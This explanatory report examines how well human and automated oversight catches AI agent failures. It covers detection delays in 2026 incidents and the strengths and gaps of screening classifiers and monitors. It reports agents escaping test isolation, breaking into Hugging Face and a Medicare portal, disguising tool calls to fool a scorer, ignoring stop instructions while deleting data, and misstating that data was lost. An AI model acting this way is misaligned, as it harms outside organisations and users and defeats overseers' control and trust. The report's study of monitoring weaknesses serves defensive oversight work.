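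AWS comes closest to recommending a schedule in its advice on standing approvals, which let an agent repeat an action without asking again. For riskier actions, it recommends either forbidding standing approvals or having someone reconfirm them "at a defined cadence", which the customer chooses. It also advises against standing approvals that cover every action of a given type. Many Claude Code users have given their agents this kind of approval for shell commands.

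The guide recommends giving each request a time limit. If nobody reviews the request in time, it should go to a second reviewer or a manager, or the system should take a safe default, usually blocking the action. Blocking an urgent payment could itself be harmful, so its time limit has to be shorter than the longest acceptable delay.

Amazon's retail business bases its review requirement on who wrote the change. After a run of outages, a senior vice-president told staff that junior and mid-level engineers need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change, according to a *Financial Times* report quoted by The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers. The rule is easy to understand and has someone with more knowledge check these changes. But it also gives the work to the people with the least spare time, so whether it catches more mistakes depends on how many changes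 each of them has to sign off.

Regulators mostly ask for oversight in proportion to risk. The Business Times describes the Monetary Authority of Singapore's guidelines this way, and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act likewise ties human oversight to a system's risks, autonomy and context of use, without naming an interval. NIST, the US standards agency, tells organisations in its AI Risk Management Framework (2023) to decide how often they will review their risk management, but doesn't suggest a frequency. A single interval would make little sense for both an AI agent that books travel and a trading system. Still, an organisation can claim on paper that almost any schedule is "in proportion to risk" unless it also writes down the fault rate, damage and catch rate it used to set the schedule.

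Evidence on those three quantities is thin, and the main experiments on people who supervise agents weren't designed to compare intervals. Yan's came closest, but it varied the number of actions people reviewed rather than the time between reviews. At the company that He and colleagues studied, every reviewer's load doubled in the same months that the agents, tools and code changed. A direct test would randomly assign similar work to, for example, hourly, daily or weekly review, then count the faults people caught and measure the damage done before they caught them.

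## How long did the failures of 2026 go unnoticed, and who noticed them?

The serious agent failures that became public in 2026 went unnoticed for between a few minutes and about three months. Users noticed the failures that happened while they were present, but when many agents ran without anyone watching, people found out through a victim, a security alarm or a later search of old records. In the two best-documented cases, agents that OpenAI was training or testing broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI had records of what the agents were doing, but nobody read and understood them in time.

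### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. According to its technical report, the 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and agents stuck on these looked for other ways to pass. They used a shared store of software packages to leave each other messages, and later got onto the internet.

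In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, conducted for METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. The agents ran commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code. According to the account quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the only customer content they reached was five datasets apparently connected with the tests.

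The agents were mainly trying to find out how OpenAI scored the test. They already had a way to produce the right answers, but expected a second check to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI had never set up that check, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

The agents often wrote openly in their reasoning about what they were doing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one agent that called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and weighed the risk against its goal. Anyone who read that line at the time would have had good reason to stop the agent. But Wijk and colleagues examined about 1,300 transcripts, and most were very long, often many millions of tokens. In six days at OpenAI, the three investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, and they didn't catch some of those agents' mistakes for some time.

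The records weren't entirely reliable either. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agent disguised a tool call as a different one at least once. All the examples Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not human reviewers. A reviewer would still have been misled about what those agents had run.

### What OpenAI's staff saw before the attack

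People at OpenAI came across parts of the problem three times before the attack:

- **Late May.** An internal team saw an agent using a message board, as well as cases of agents reaching the internet without permission. The first message dated from 12 May, so this took about two weeks.
- **27 June.** A security tool raised an alarm about suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and recognised that the agents were using the package store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
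- **5 July.** The store had stopped working under the volume of agent activity. Responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it, took it offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and rebuilt it.

The rebuild cleared the message board, but OpenAI describes this as a side effect. The leaders responsible for the response on 5 July didn't know the board existed or understand why communication between the agents mattered. Tests of the models' hacking ability resumed on 7 July. By the end of 8 July, the agents had internet access again and had set up a new board.

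Some OpenAI staff had seen the message board in May and others in June, but the people who decided whether testing could resume had not connected these sightings. The detection delay was about two weeks if it ended when any employee first saw the problem, or 69 days, from 12 May to 20 July, if it ended when responders deliberately shut down the boards.

On 27 June, the responders noticed the evidence but judged that it didn't require them to stop the run. This failure came at a later step than the one most approval experiments measure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as having missed and failed to act on several warnings. That is fair, although the warnings are clearer in hindsight. A message board inside a test of hacking skills may have seemed like a curiosity, since the agents were there to find weaknesses in software.

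Rebuilding the store on 5 July also dealt with the damage but not its cause. The model behind most of the attack had been in training while the earlier message board was running, and OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around their limits. Deleting the old messages couldn't undo the effects of that training. A responder who knew this would probably have kept the tests switched off for longer.

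### From the break-in to its discovery

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits the detection to an AI-assisted system that sorts security alerts and connects related ones. The agents first extracted internal data from one of Hugging Face's servers early on Saturday 11 July. The company's security team had cut off their network access by the afternoon of Monday 13 July, so it detected the intrusion at most about 58 hours after that first extraction.

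Hugging Face could have noticed the intrusion sooner. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) summarises the company's later report, for which it reconstructed about 17,600 actions. Several of the company's security systems produced signals during the attack, but nobody gave the signals high enough priority or connected them at the time. The attack also took place largely over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

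The security team was only partly responsible for ending the attack. Many of the agents' runs, including those of the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified, ended around the start of 12 July, before Hugging Face cut the agents off. The investigators don't know why those runs ended.

When Hugging Face announced the intrusion, it didn't know whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI found the connection only after an alarm on 19 July about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems. Responders found Hugging Face credentials in files saved during that investigation. On 20 July, about nine days after the break-in, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials and that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

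OpenAI might have taken longer to notice if the agents had left its own systems alone, because the activity that set off the alarm wasn't part of the attack on Hugging Face. Even on OpenAI's systems, the agents had forged administrator credentials on 13 July, six days before the alarm.

OpenAI's monitoring tool reported unusual activity at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, but responders didn't begin stopping the test runs until 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of an underlying machine and created an administrator account. Detecting a failure quickly limits the damage only if someone understands the alarm and has the authority and the means to stop the work quickly.

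OpenAI's planned changes address the response to alarms more directly than detection. If the teams that receive an alarm can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity. It also plans to decide in advance who may stop a run and to build tools that can halt many runs at once. Under the 30-minute rule, the on-call staff on 27 June would have needed a reason to let the test continue. But staff could still quickly dismiss a true alarm because the behaviour seems normal for a hacking test.

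### How much of this account comes from OpenAI?

OpenAI supplied the timeline of what its employees knew. Wijk and colleagues had access to the message board and the agents' transcripts, but their investigation didn't cover how OpenAI had detected or handled the incident. OpenAI also set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report says otherwise.

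On the discussion site LessWrong, a commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* criticized these terms as very restrictive and argued that OpenAI had demanded them and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted access comparable to that of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

Some parts of OpenAI's account are easier to trust than others. Hugging Face published its own timeline of the intrusion, and noze found nothing in it that contradicts OpenAI's. The admissions about May and June make OpenAI look worse, so it had little reason to invent them. It would have had more reason to leave out a fourth warning, if there was one.

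### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI model in training or testing broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. According to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*, it had been asked to research public spending on skin medicines in communities in the state of Victoria. When it had trouble finding the figures, it entered non-public parts of the system, ran commands, read internal files and credentials, and saved some files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened medical records or individual patients' data.

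OpenAI learned of the break-in in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, through a publicly listed email address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). By then, 84 days had passed since the break-in. OpenAI took between 44 and 74 days to find out, depending on the day in August, and another 10 to 40 days to tell the government.

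OpenAI discovered the break-in while going back over training incidents after the attack on Hugging Face. The evidence had been in its records since June, but nobody had searched them for this kind of behaviour. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October with a suggestion that the break-in "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. He explained the delay by saying that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first.

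OpenAI knew about the incident and chose to delay reporting it, so the delay was not due to a reviewer's inattention. It kept the people who ran the portal from checking their own system, where they might have found something missing from OpenAI's records. Kwon told the hearing that the company now informs those affected even when it has only partial information.

The same review has led OpenAI to notify more than 100 organisations around the world of incidents involving its agents. According to Information Age, OpenAI is spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of data. It is also reviewing its agents' tests from as far back as November 2025.

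A more recent case came to light much faster. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon said OpenAI now monitors models in training as they work, with an alarm that goes off if one uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. He said this let the company alert the state government of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. By then, OpenAI was also under intense public pressure to report quickly, so the monitoring may not fully explain the speed.

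### Test failures at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests that went back to April. The Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). The disclosure came three to four months after the earliest test. Anthropic may have known about some of the breaches earlier, so this is an upper limit on how long it took to notice them.

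The disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. Anthropic has since searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for break-ins at Australian government websites, and its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Sydney hearing that it had found none. This is useful evidence, but its strength depends on how likely the search was to recognise a break-in.

Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems in tests before release, as Axios noted in August. Meta's admission confirms that such failures aren't limited to one company, but it doesn't show how long anyone took to notice.

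### When a user was present

In two widely discussed cases, a user's presence did little to prevent data loss. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described on X how OpenClaw, an open-source agent, had started deleting her email, although she had told it to suggest what to delete and wait for her approval. She saw the deletions on her phone and told the agent to stop, but it carried on until she ran to the computer it was working on and stopped it there. She believed it had lost her original instruction when it shortened its record of their conversation to save space.

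Yue noticed the problem almost immediately and judged it correctly, but the means of stopping it failed. She could have prevented the deletions only by denying the agent permission to delete mail. A stop button that worked from her phone would have saved some of the mail.

An older case had a similar cause. In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, an investor who was using it to build an app. Lemkin had told it to make no more changes, but it ran the command without asking for approval, so he had no chance to stop it. The agent also told him that the data couldn't be recovered, but he restored it. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, which protects users even when they aren't paying attention.

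In both cases, the user had stated a limit in words, which the agent could ignore or forget. Denying the agent the relevant permission would have enforced the limit.

### The delays compared

| What the agents did | Evidence available | Who noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanged forbidden messages at OpenAI, from 12 May | The messages and the agents' transcripts | An internal team, then on-call responders | About two weeks until someone saw it; 69 days until responders deliberately shut the boards down |
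| Broke into Hugging Face, from 11 July | Security signals at Hugging Face; transcripts at OpenAI | Hugging Face, helped by AI; OpenAI later | At most 58 hours for Hugging Face; about nine days for OpenAI |
| Forged administrator credentials at OpenAI, on 13 July | Security logs and transcripts | OpenAI's monitoring tool | Six days |
| Broke into the Medicare portal, on 18 June | OpenAI's training records | OpenAI, in a later search | 44 to 74 days for OpenAI; 84 for the government |
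| Broke into a New South Wales government system, around the end of September | Live monitoring of training | OpenAI | Within 48 hours |
| Breached three organisations in Anthropic's tests, from April | Transcripts of the tests | Anthropic disclosed it | Three to four months at most |
| Deleted Summer Yue's email, in February | The inbox itself | The user | Almost none |
| Deleted Jason Lemkin's database, in July 2025 | The missing data | The user | Unclear, but he was still working with the agent |

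The delays measure different things. Some end when an employee saw a sign of trouble, and others when a company told the victim or the public. The lost data was also much easier to notice than the break-ins because the user needed it, whereas nobody at Medicare was missing anything after the break-in there.

Evidence existed in every case, so better record-keeping alone would not have shortened the longest delays. OpenAI searched the records for the relevant behaviour only after Hugging Face had been attacked. Reviewing the same transcripts daily or weekly could have revealed the Medicare break-in within days, but only if the reviewer had recognised it among an enormous number of harmless runs.

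### Why published incidents are a poor sample

Nobody can work out a typical detection delay from these cases, because public cases leave out every failure that nobody noticed. They also leave out most failures that someone caught early, since a blocked deletion or a corrected booking isn't news.

Delays measured only from published failures can be misleading. Suppose agents cause 100 failures. People catch 70 within an hour and tell no one, find 20 after three months and publish them, and never find the other 10. The median delay is three months among the published failures but less than an hour among all 100, so the published cases make supervision look worse than it ordinarily is. They also leave out the 10 failures that no one found, which makes supervision look better than it is in the most serious cases.

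Lists of recent failures are also likely to contain too many that were found quickly. A break-in from September 2026 that takes six months to find can't appear in any list until March 2027. This is another reason for caution about the 48 hours in New South Wales, since any failures from the same weeks that take longer to find are not yet known.

The cases aren't independent either. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in because it was searching its records after the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic searched for similar cases in Australia for the same reason. If Hugging Face had been less alert, several of these incidents might still be unknown. A company that searches harder will also find more failures, so the number it reports is a poor measure of how well it supervises its agents.

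According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has collected 44 cases of misbehaviour by large AI companies' agents, such as escaping from a test, inventing results or doing something the user didn't want. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead or review the investigation of the worst ones. Without the total number of agent runs, even a complete list of incidents couldn't show how often agents fail. Mandatory reporting, which Australia is considering and OpenAI says it would welcome, would keep fewer known failures private, but it wouldn't reveal failures that companies haven't found.

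Most of the break-ins also happened in conditions that differ from supervised work. The agents in the Hugging Face case ran without the safeguards that customers get, many of them had impossible tasks, and no user was waiting for the result. In preliminary experiments by OpenAI, agents could break into systems outside their task less than a hundredth as often when they had the instructions and software of its commercial products. OpenAI has an interest in this result because it sells those products, but the direction is plausible. The frequency of break-ins in these tests is therefore a poor guide to how an agent that books an employee's travel will behave.

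The human side of these cases probably applies better to ordinary companies. An ordinary company can also have one team that sees a warning and another that decides whether the agents keep running, and it is likely to have fewer security staff than OpenAI. It may also have less reason to search its records, because no outside company like Hugging Face will have told it that something was wrong.

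## Does it help to let software screen the actions first?

Screening software stops many dangerous actions that people would approve by habit, but it works much better on some dangers than on others. In tests of Claude Code's auto mode, the screening classifier missed about 6% of attempts to send data to outsiders, but 70% of the unauthorised actions it checked that followed ambiguous requests. It also can't check content it isn't given, such as the contents of a script that a harmless-looking command runs.

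### How auto mode divides the work

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to tidy up a project and then goes to lunch. In manual mode, the first command that needed approval would wait until the developer came back. Anthropic describes what happens in auto mode instead:

1. Fixed rules let the safest actions through. These include reading and searching files, editing files inside the project folder, and anything covered by the user's own narrow allow-rules. Auto mode ignores very broad allow-rules, such as one for all Python commands, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.
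2. The classifier gives a quick yes or no on every other action, such as a shell command or a request to a website. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
3. If the quick check flags the action, the classifier looks at the same information again and reasons in writing before it decides.
4. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route instead of working around the block. The agent can also ask the user.
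5. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If it is running without a user present, it stops.

The classifier compares each action with more than twenty block rules and a short list of exceptions, then checks whether the user authorised it. It should interpret requests narrowly. "Clean up my branches", for example, doesn't authorise the agent to delete a batch of branches (separate versions of the code) from a shared server. The classifier should never approve some actions, such as sending passwords to an outside address. According to Anthropic, a user who wants one of these has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

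The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so they can't lead it to a bad decision. It also doesn't see tool results, because a web page or file could contain instructions planted by an attacker. A separate check scans those results and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, a classifier that can't see the tools' output can't tell whether the agent looked up the right job or guessed. Anthropic accepts this limitation because hiding the output protects against planted instructions. It also found that the classifier was worse at spotting overreach when it could read everything. By August, Anthropic had given the classifier a few selected facts, such as whether the agent is about to publish code in a public or a private place.

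Auto mode has spread quickly. It became the default in Claude Code on three plans, and two months later, on 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that from the following week it would also be the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a third-party guide, found on 12 November that interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan. Sessions without a user present, agents built with Anthropic's developer kit and the configuration for US health data still started in manual mode.

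Many app users aren't programmers and may ask an agent to send email or book travel. Anthropic's published test data cover only Claude Code, so they don't show how well the classifier screens those actions.

### Why the published miss rates differ so much

In March, Anthropic reported tests of the classifier on three sets of actions. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic staff. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 invented attempts to send data to outsiders, and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions.

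The 17% miss rate that Anthropic calls "the honest number" comes from about nine missed actions, so the true rate for similar cases could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 52 cases include only actions that an employee refused at the time or that someone flagged later. They leave out overreach that nobody noticed, which the classifier may also be more likely to miss.

A miss rate of 17% per action can mean a higher risk per session. If an agent tries three versions of the same dangerous action, and each has an independent 17% chance of getting through, there is about a 43% chance (1 − 0.83³) that at least one succeeds before three blocks in a row bring in the user. This estimate is pessimistic, because most agents should respond to a block by doing something safer, and a classifier that blocks one version will probably block a similar one.

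Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later tested auto mode by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. That figure combines the attacks Anthropic had seen with others that Apollo kept secret. On the secret attacks, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. This is good evidence that the improvement extended beyond the attacks Anthropic had studied. But Anthropic didn't publish a new false alarm rate, so some of the gain could come from blocking more actions overall.

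The worst results come from an independent test in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), which gave Claude Code 128 requests that had a clear purpose but often unclear limits. In one, the user asked it to "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" on a computer cluster where similarly named jobs belonged to other tickets or other people. Other requests involved deleting branches, deleting stored files and restarting services. The researchers decided in advance which items the agent could touch, then checked each of the 253 actions that changed something.

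| Test | Dangerous actions in it | Share missed | Acceptable actions wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | 1,000 invented attempts to send data out | 5.7% | 0.4%, on separate ordinary work |
| Anthropic, March | 52 real cases of overreach | 17% | 0.4%, on separate ordinary work |
| Apollo Research, after improvements | Synthetic attacks in coding sessions | 7% | Not published |
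| Ji and colleagues, actions the classifier judged | 91 unauthorised actions after mostly ambiguous requests | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Ji and colleagues, all actions | The same, plus 51 file edits | 81.0% | 19.8% |

These results differ because the tests contained different kinds of danger. A command that posts a password to an unknown website is visibly dangerous, but one that cancels job 4819 instead of job 4812 looks legitimate, so the classifier has to work out which job the user meant. Anthropic found the same weakness in its own test. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it.

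On Ji and colleagues' requests, the classifier blocked unauthorised and authorised actions at nearly the same rate, 27 of the 91 unauthorised actions it judged (30%) and 22 of the 69 authorised ones (32%). That gives a d', the signal detection measure of how well two categories are distinguished, of about zero, whereas Anthropic's miss rate of 17% and false-alarm rate of 0.4% would give about 3.6. The authorised figure may be somewhat inflated because the agent sometimes retried blocked commands, and each retry was counted. The classifier blocked more of both kinds when the request involved live systems, which suggests that it responded to how risky an action looked and not to whether the user had authorised it.

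The remaining misses came from the fixed rules. In some sessions the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting a stored file, so it edited the project's list of files directly. Auto mode allows such edits without running the classifier, on the assumption that the user can review and reverse them later. That assumption is reasonable for program code but not for a file that controls a running system.

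Ji and colleagues designed these cases to be difficult, with permitted and forbidden items side by side, so the 81% is a poor guide to ordinary work. They tested one agent model on simulated systems. Another Claude model judged the actions, and a person who checked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since April, but the additions it announced in August mostly concern code and where the agent sends it. They wouldn't give the classifier a way to identify who owns a computing job.

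### Harm hidden inside an ordinary command

Some commands are dangerous only because of the code they run. A user may ask an agent to update a database with a command the project provides, without knowing that the command also deletes three tables.

*Shall We Approve?* tests this problem with 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. With auto mode, 62.7% of the tasks ended in harm. The researchers then replaced the classifier with a system that runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace, records what changed and shows a summary to a model, which decides whether to keep the result. The share of tasks ending in harm fell to 6.9%. The new system wrongly blocked 2.0% of the matching harmless tasks, compared with 3.9% for auto mode.

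The researchers ran auto mode with an OpenAI model instead of Anthropic's own classifier, so the 62.7% measures auto mode's design and may not match the product. They also built the system that performed best. But both conditions used the same agent and the same judging model, so the improvement must have come from the rest of the system, chiefly the evidence it supplied. A stricter classifier would not have solved the problem. When the researchers' own model judged the same tasks without seeing the effects, it prevented more harm than auto mode but blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks.

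Approval took about three seconds with evidence from running the command in a sealed copy first, roughly as long as without it. However, this works only for effects that the software can contain and undo. It can't send a trial email to a customer and then take it back, and a malicious program could run harmlessly in the sealed copy and do its damage later.

### Did real sessions go better?

The only published evidence on harm in everyday use is Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, which found serious unrequested harm in 2.4% of those under auto mode and 6.3% of those under manual approval. The sessions date from May and June 2026 and come from users who had agreed to share their data. A model scored each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm meant a score of at least 7 out of 10, where 7 corresponds to deleting rows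 from a live database. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity.

The two groups of users may have differed, and the percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode produced 24 seriously harmful sessions, but the safety systems flagged 1,000 sessions with auto mode and only 381 with manual approval. The seriously harmful share of flagged sessions would then be 2.4% with auto mode and 6.3% with manual approval. This could happen if the safety systems also flagged many sessions in which the classifier had already stopped the agent. To rule it out, Anthropic would have to publish how many sessions there were in each mode and how many it flagged.

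### Can software find the choices an agent didn't mention?

A classifier like the one in auto mode looks for forbidden actions, but many important errors consist of permitted actions. For example, an agent may drop incomplete records from an analysis or change how it scores an answer without telling the user. Wang and colleagues' annotations suggested that an independent automated judge could have caught the error in 70 of 95 failed runs, though a real judge might have caught fewer.

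Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a test called AgentMonBench to measure this. A monitor, here a language model that reads an agent's work, has to identify consequential choices and point to the evidence for them. The test has three parts, each with 100 examples:

- In the first, the researchers deleted requirements from a task description, and the monitor has to notice which behaviours in the finished code the description no longer covers.
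- In the second, they changed five behaviours in a working program without causing any existing test to fail. These are silent defects.
- The third uses real coding sessions, cut off just before the user objected to something the agent had done. The monitor has to find the choice that the user was about to question, such as deleting saved data that the user wanted to keep.

Sun and colleagues tested eight models. Each first read the original material, then a version in which software had grouped related pieces of evidence and linked them to the task. All scores run from 0 to 1.

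| What the score measures | Original material, worst to best model | Organised evidence, worst to best model |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the deleted requirements | 0.12 to 0.49 | 0.22 to 0.56 |
| Explaining the changed behaviour correctly | 0.13 to 0.69 | 0.16 to 0.73 |
| Identifying the choice the user questioned | 0.26 to 0.51 | 0.28 to 0.52 |
| Citing at least one correct piece of evidence for that choice | 0.34 to 0.55 | 0.37 to 0.61 |

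In the real sessions, even the best monitors failed to cite any of the right evidence in about four cases out of ten. Organising the evidence helped all eight models find the relevant parts, but helped much less with understanding what they meant. For three of the models, the average share of sessions with correct evidence fell from 67% in the shortest third of the original material to 42% in the longest third, and long sessions are the ones people most need help with.

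The test probably overstates the monitors' ability in one respect, because the real sessions contain only choices that a user noticed and objected to. The scores for these sessions also don't show how many trivial choices a monitor would flag along with the important one. Other language models graded most of the answers, although correct evidence is counted mechanically.

A monitor with these scores could still be useful as a second reader. Sun and colleagues connected their method to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in five research tasks adapted from real problems. In one task, a test of an online service had passed only because the program reused a saved response. With the monitor, the agent told the user that nobody had checked the live connection. Five selected cases can't show how often this would happen, but they illustrate a different use of people's time from a permission prompt, because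 the user gets a specific question and the evidence for answering it.

### Sending people only the doubtful cases

In selective review, software decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a person. How much this helps depends on how well the software's uncertainty estimates predict its mistakes.

Suppose software makes 100 decisions and gets 90 right, and a person corrects every mistake they see. The organisation wants 96 right decisions, so the person has to see six of the ten mistakes. If the software picks cases at random, it has to send 60. If mistakes are three times as common among the cases it doubts as they are overall, it can send 20, a third as many, and achieve the same reliability. Real reviewers miss some of the mistakes they see, so they would need more cases to reach the same result, or might never reach it.

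Auto mode makes little use of selective review. The classifier normally blocks an action without asking the user, who is involved only if the agent asks or the blocks accumulate. But Anthropic's March figures give a rough idea of what selective review might add. The quick first check flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of real cases of overreach. The second check cut the false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%, so it wrongly cleared about a tenth of the cases of overreach. A person could review the actions that the first check flagged and the second cleared.

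If 10 in every 10,000 actions were dangerous (an invented figure), that person would see about 810 harmless actions and one dangerous one. Reviewing them would take more than three and a half hours at 16 seconds each, the median for the simplest approval screen in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. The reviewer might still miss the dangerous action, because people often overlook rare targets. An organisation could reasonably pay for this review to protect a customer database, but for most work it would need a much better way to choose which actions to review.

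Dropping the second check and sending people everything the first check flags would be worse. Reviewers would have to catch about 89% of the dangerous actions it flags to match the 83% that the classifier catches alone. None of the approval experiments with people came close to 89%, even when half of the requests were unsafe.

### The case for and against screening

Supporters of screening argue that people should spend their attention on the few decisions that need it. Anthropic points out that permission prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. Part of this argument has direct experimental support, since the classifier blocked 89% of the planted dangerous commands while the paid testers blocked only 13.6%. Screening should also be compared with no check at all, because a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions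 used to start with prompts off. Even on Ji and colleagues' difficult requests, the agent completed slightly more tasks safely with auto mode than without any check (32.8% compared with 29.7%).

Much less evidence supports the claim that people will use the saved attention to review the remaining decisions better. People in Yan's experiment caught no more overreach when software handled the routine requests, and nobody has shown that screening out more requests would help.

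Willison objects to relying on a model for protection because it can judge the same action differently on different occasions. He prefers a sandbox, which restricts the agent's access to files and the internet by fixed rules. For example, auto mode's default exceptions let an agent install the packages that a project lists, and when he wrote in March, attackers had just tampered with one widely available package, LiteLLM. Anthropic agrees that sandboxes are safe but says they take a lot of upkeep, because someone has to configure each new ability and many tasks need access to things outside the sandbox.

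The two methods cover different dangers, so it is better to combine them than to choose between them. A sandbox can prevent an agent from sending a password to a stranger, however convincing the agent's reasons are. But it can't distinguish between deleting the file the user meant and deleting another one inside the sandbox. According to *Shall We Approve?*, OpenAI's Codex already works in a similar way, with an automatic reviewer that by default examines only requests to go beyond the sandbox.

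Another objection, plausible where the classifier and the agent use related models, is that they may share blind spots, so that screening hides exactly the failures that most need a person. In Ji and colleagues' test, the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model that Anthropic had named as its classifier in March. But nobody reran the test with a different classifier to see whether it missed less. The hidden-harm experiment suggests that using another company's model isn't enough. The agent and the classifier there came from different companies, but both lacked information, and most of the harm still got through. Anthropic's testers didn't make up for the classifier's blind spots either.

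Critics also worry that if software handles nearly everything, the people who remain responsible will see few alarms and get less practice in judging them. Gusto, a payroll software company that uses auto mode, reports that it blocks an action in about 10% of sessions, and the agent deals with many of those blocks without the user. Research on visual search and older kinds of automation supports both worries, and Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument about lost practice to agents. Nobody has tested either effect on people who use a screening classifier.

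The effect would matter most when auto mode returns control to the user. That happens after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in total, which false alarms alone would rarely cause at the 0.4% rate Anthropic measured. The user, who may have been away for an hour and hasn't followed the work, then has to approve or reject the next command in one of the few sessions where something has probably gone wrong.

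## How can an organisation test whether its reviewers catch anything?

An organisation can test its reviewers by placing known errors in their ordinary work and counting how many they stop. This is called a seeded test, and airports have long used it on baggage screeners. A team needs dozens of planted errors for a useful result, and comparing individual reviewers fairly can take hundreds per person. Neither the EU's AI Act nor Singapore's guidance for financial firms appears to require such a test.

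### Why ordinary records don't show a catch rate

Suppose the company whose agent books travel has three reviewers. Their approval rate alone can't show whether they catch errors, because it also depends on how many of the bookings are wrong.

Review time is also a poor measure, partly because it can include time when the page is open but the reviewer is away. Even actual reading time can mislead. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people spent the longest on one approval screen but refused more unsafe requests with another. Asking reviewers how confident they are doesn't help either, since programmers who missed silent defects were nearly as confident as those who fixed them.

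To calculate a catch rate, the company has to know which bookings were wrong before anyone reviews them. Waiting for travellers to complain wouldn't provide this, because complaints come late and reveal only the errors that someone noticed.

### How to run a seeded test

The company first collects mistakes that its agent has made or could plausibly make, such as reading 5/12 as 12 May or booking a hotel in Lisbon, Ohio. Each should come with the confident summary the agent would normally write. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026), which describes an analysis by researchers at Oxford and SaferAI, warns that reviewers tend to accept an agent's account of its work. A planted error without that account would be unrealistically easy to catch.

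The errors should also vary in difficulty, because the score depends largely on which errors are chosen. In the experiment with planted code defects, the share of programmers who fixed each defect ranged from 8% to 75%.

Someone then adds the wrong bookings to the ordinary queue at unpredictable times. They should also add some correct bookings that look odd, such as a trip that really is on 12 May, to measure the false alarm rate.

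Approving a planted error must not cause real harm. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, a seeded test, met this condition by changing only the text of the prompt. The travel company could disconnect its planted bookings from the payment system. Finished work needs more protection because colleagues may start using it. For code, the company could automatically block the release of any change that contains a planted defect. One person could also keep a list of the defects and remove those that reviewers approve.

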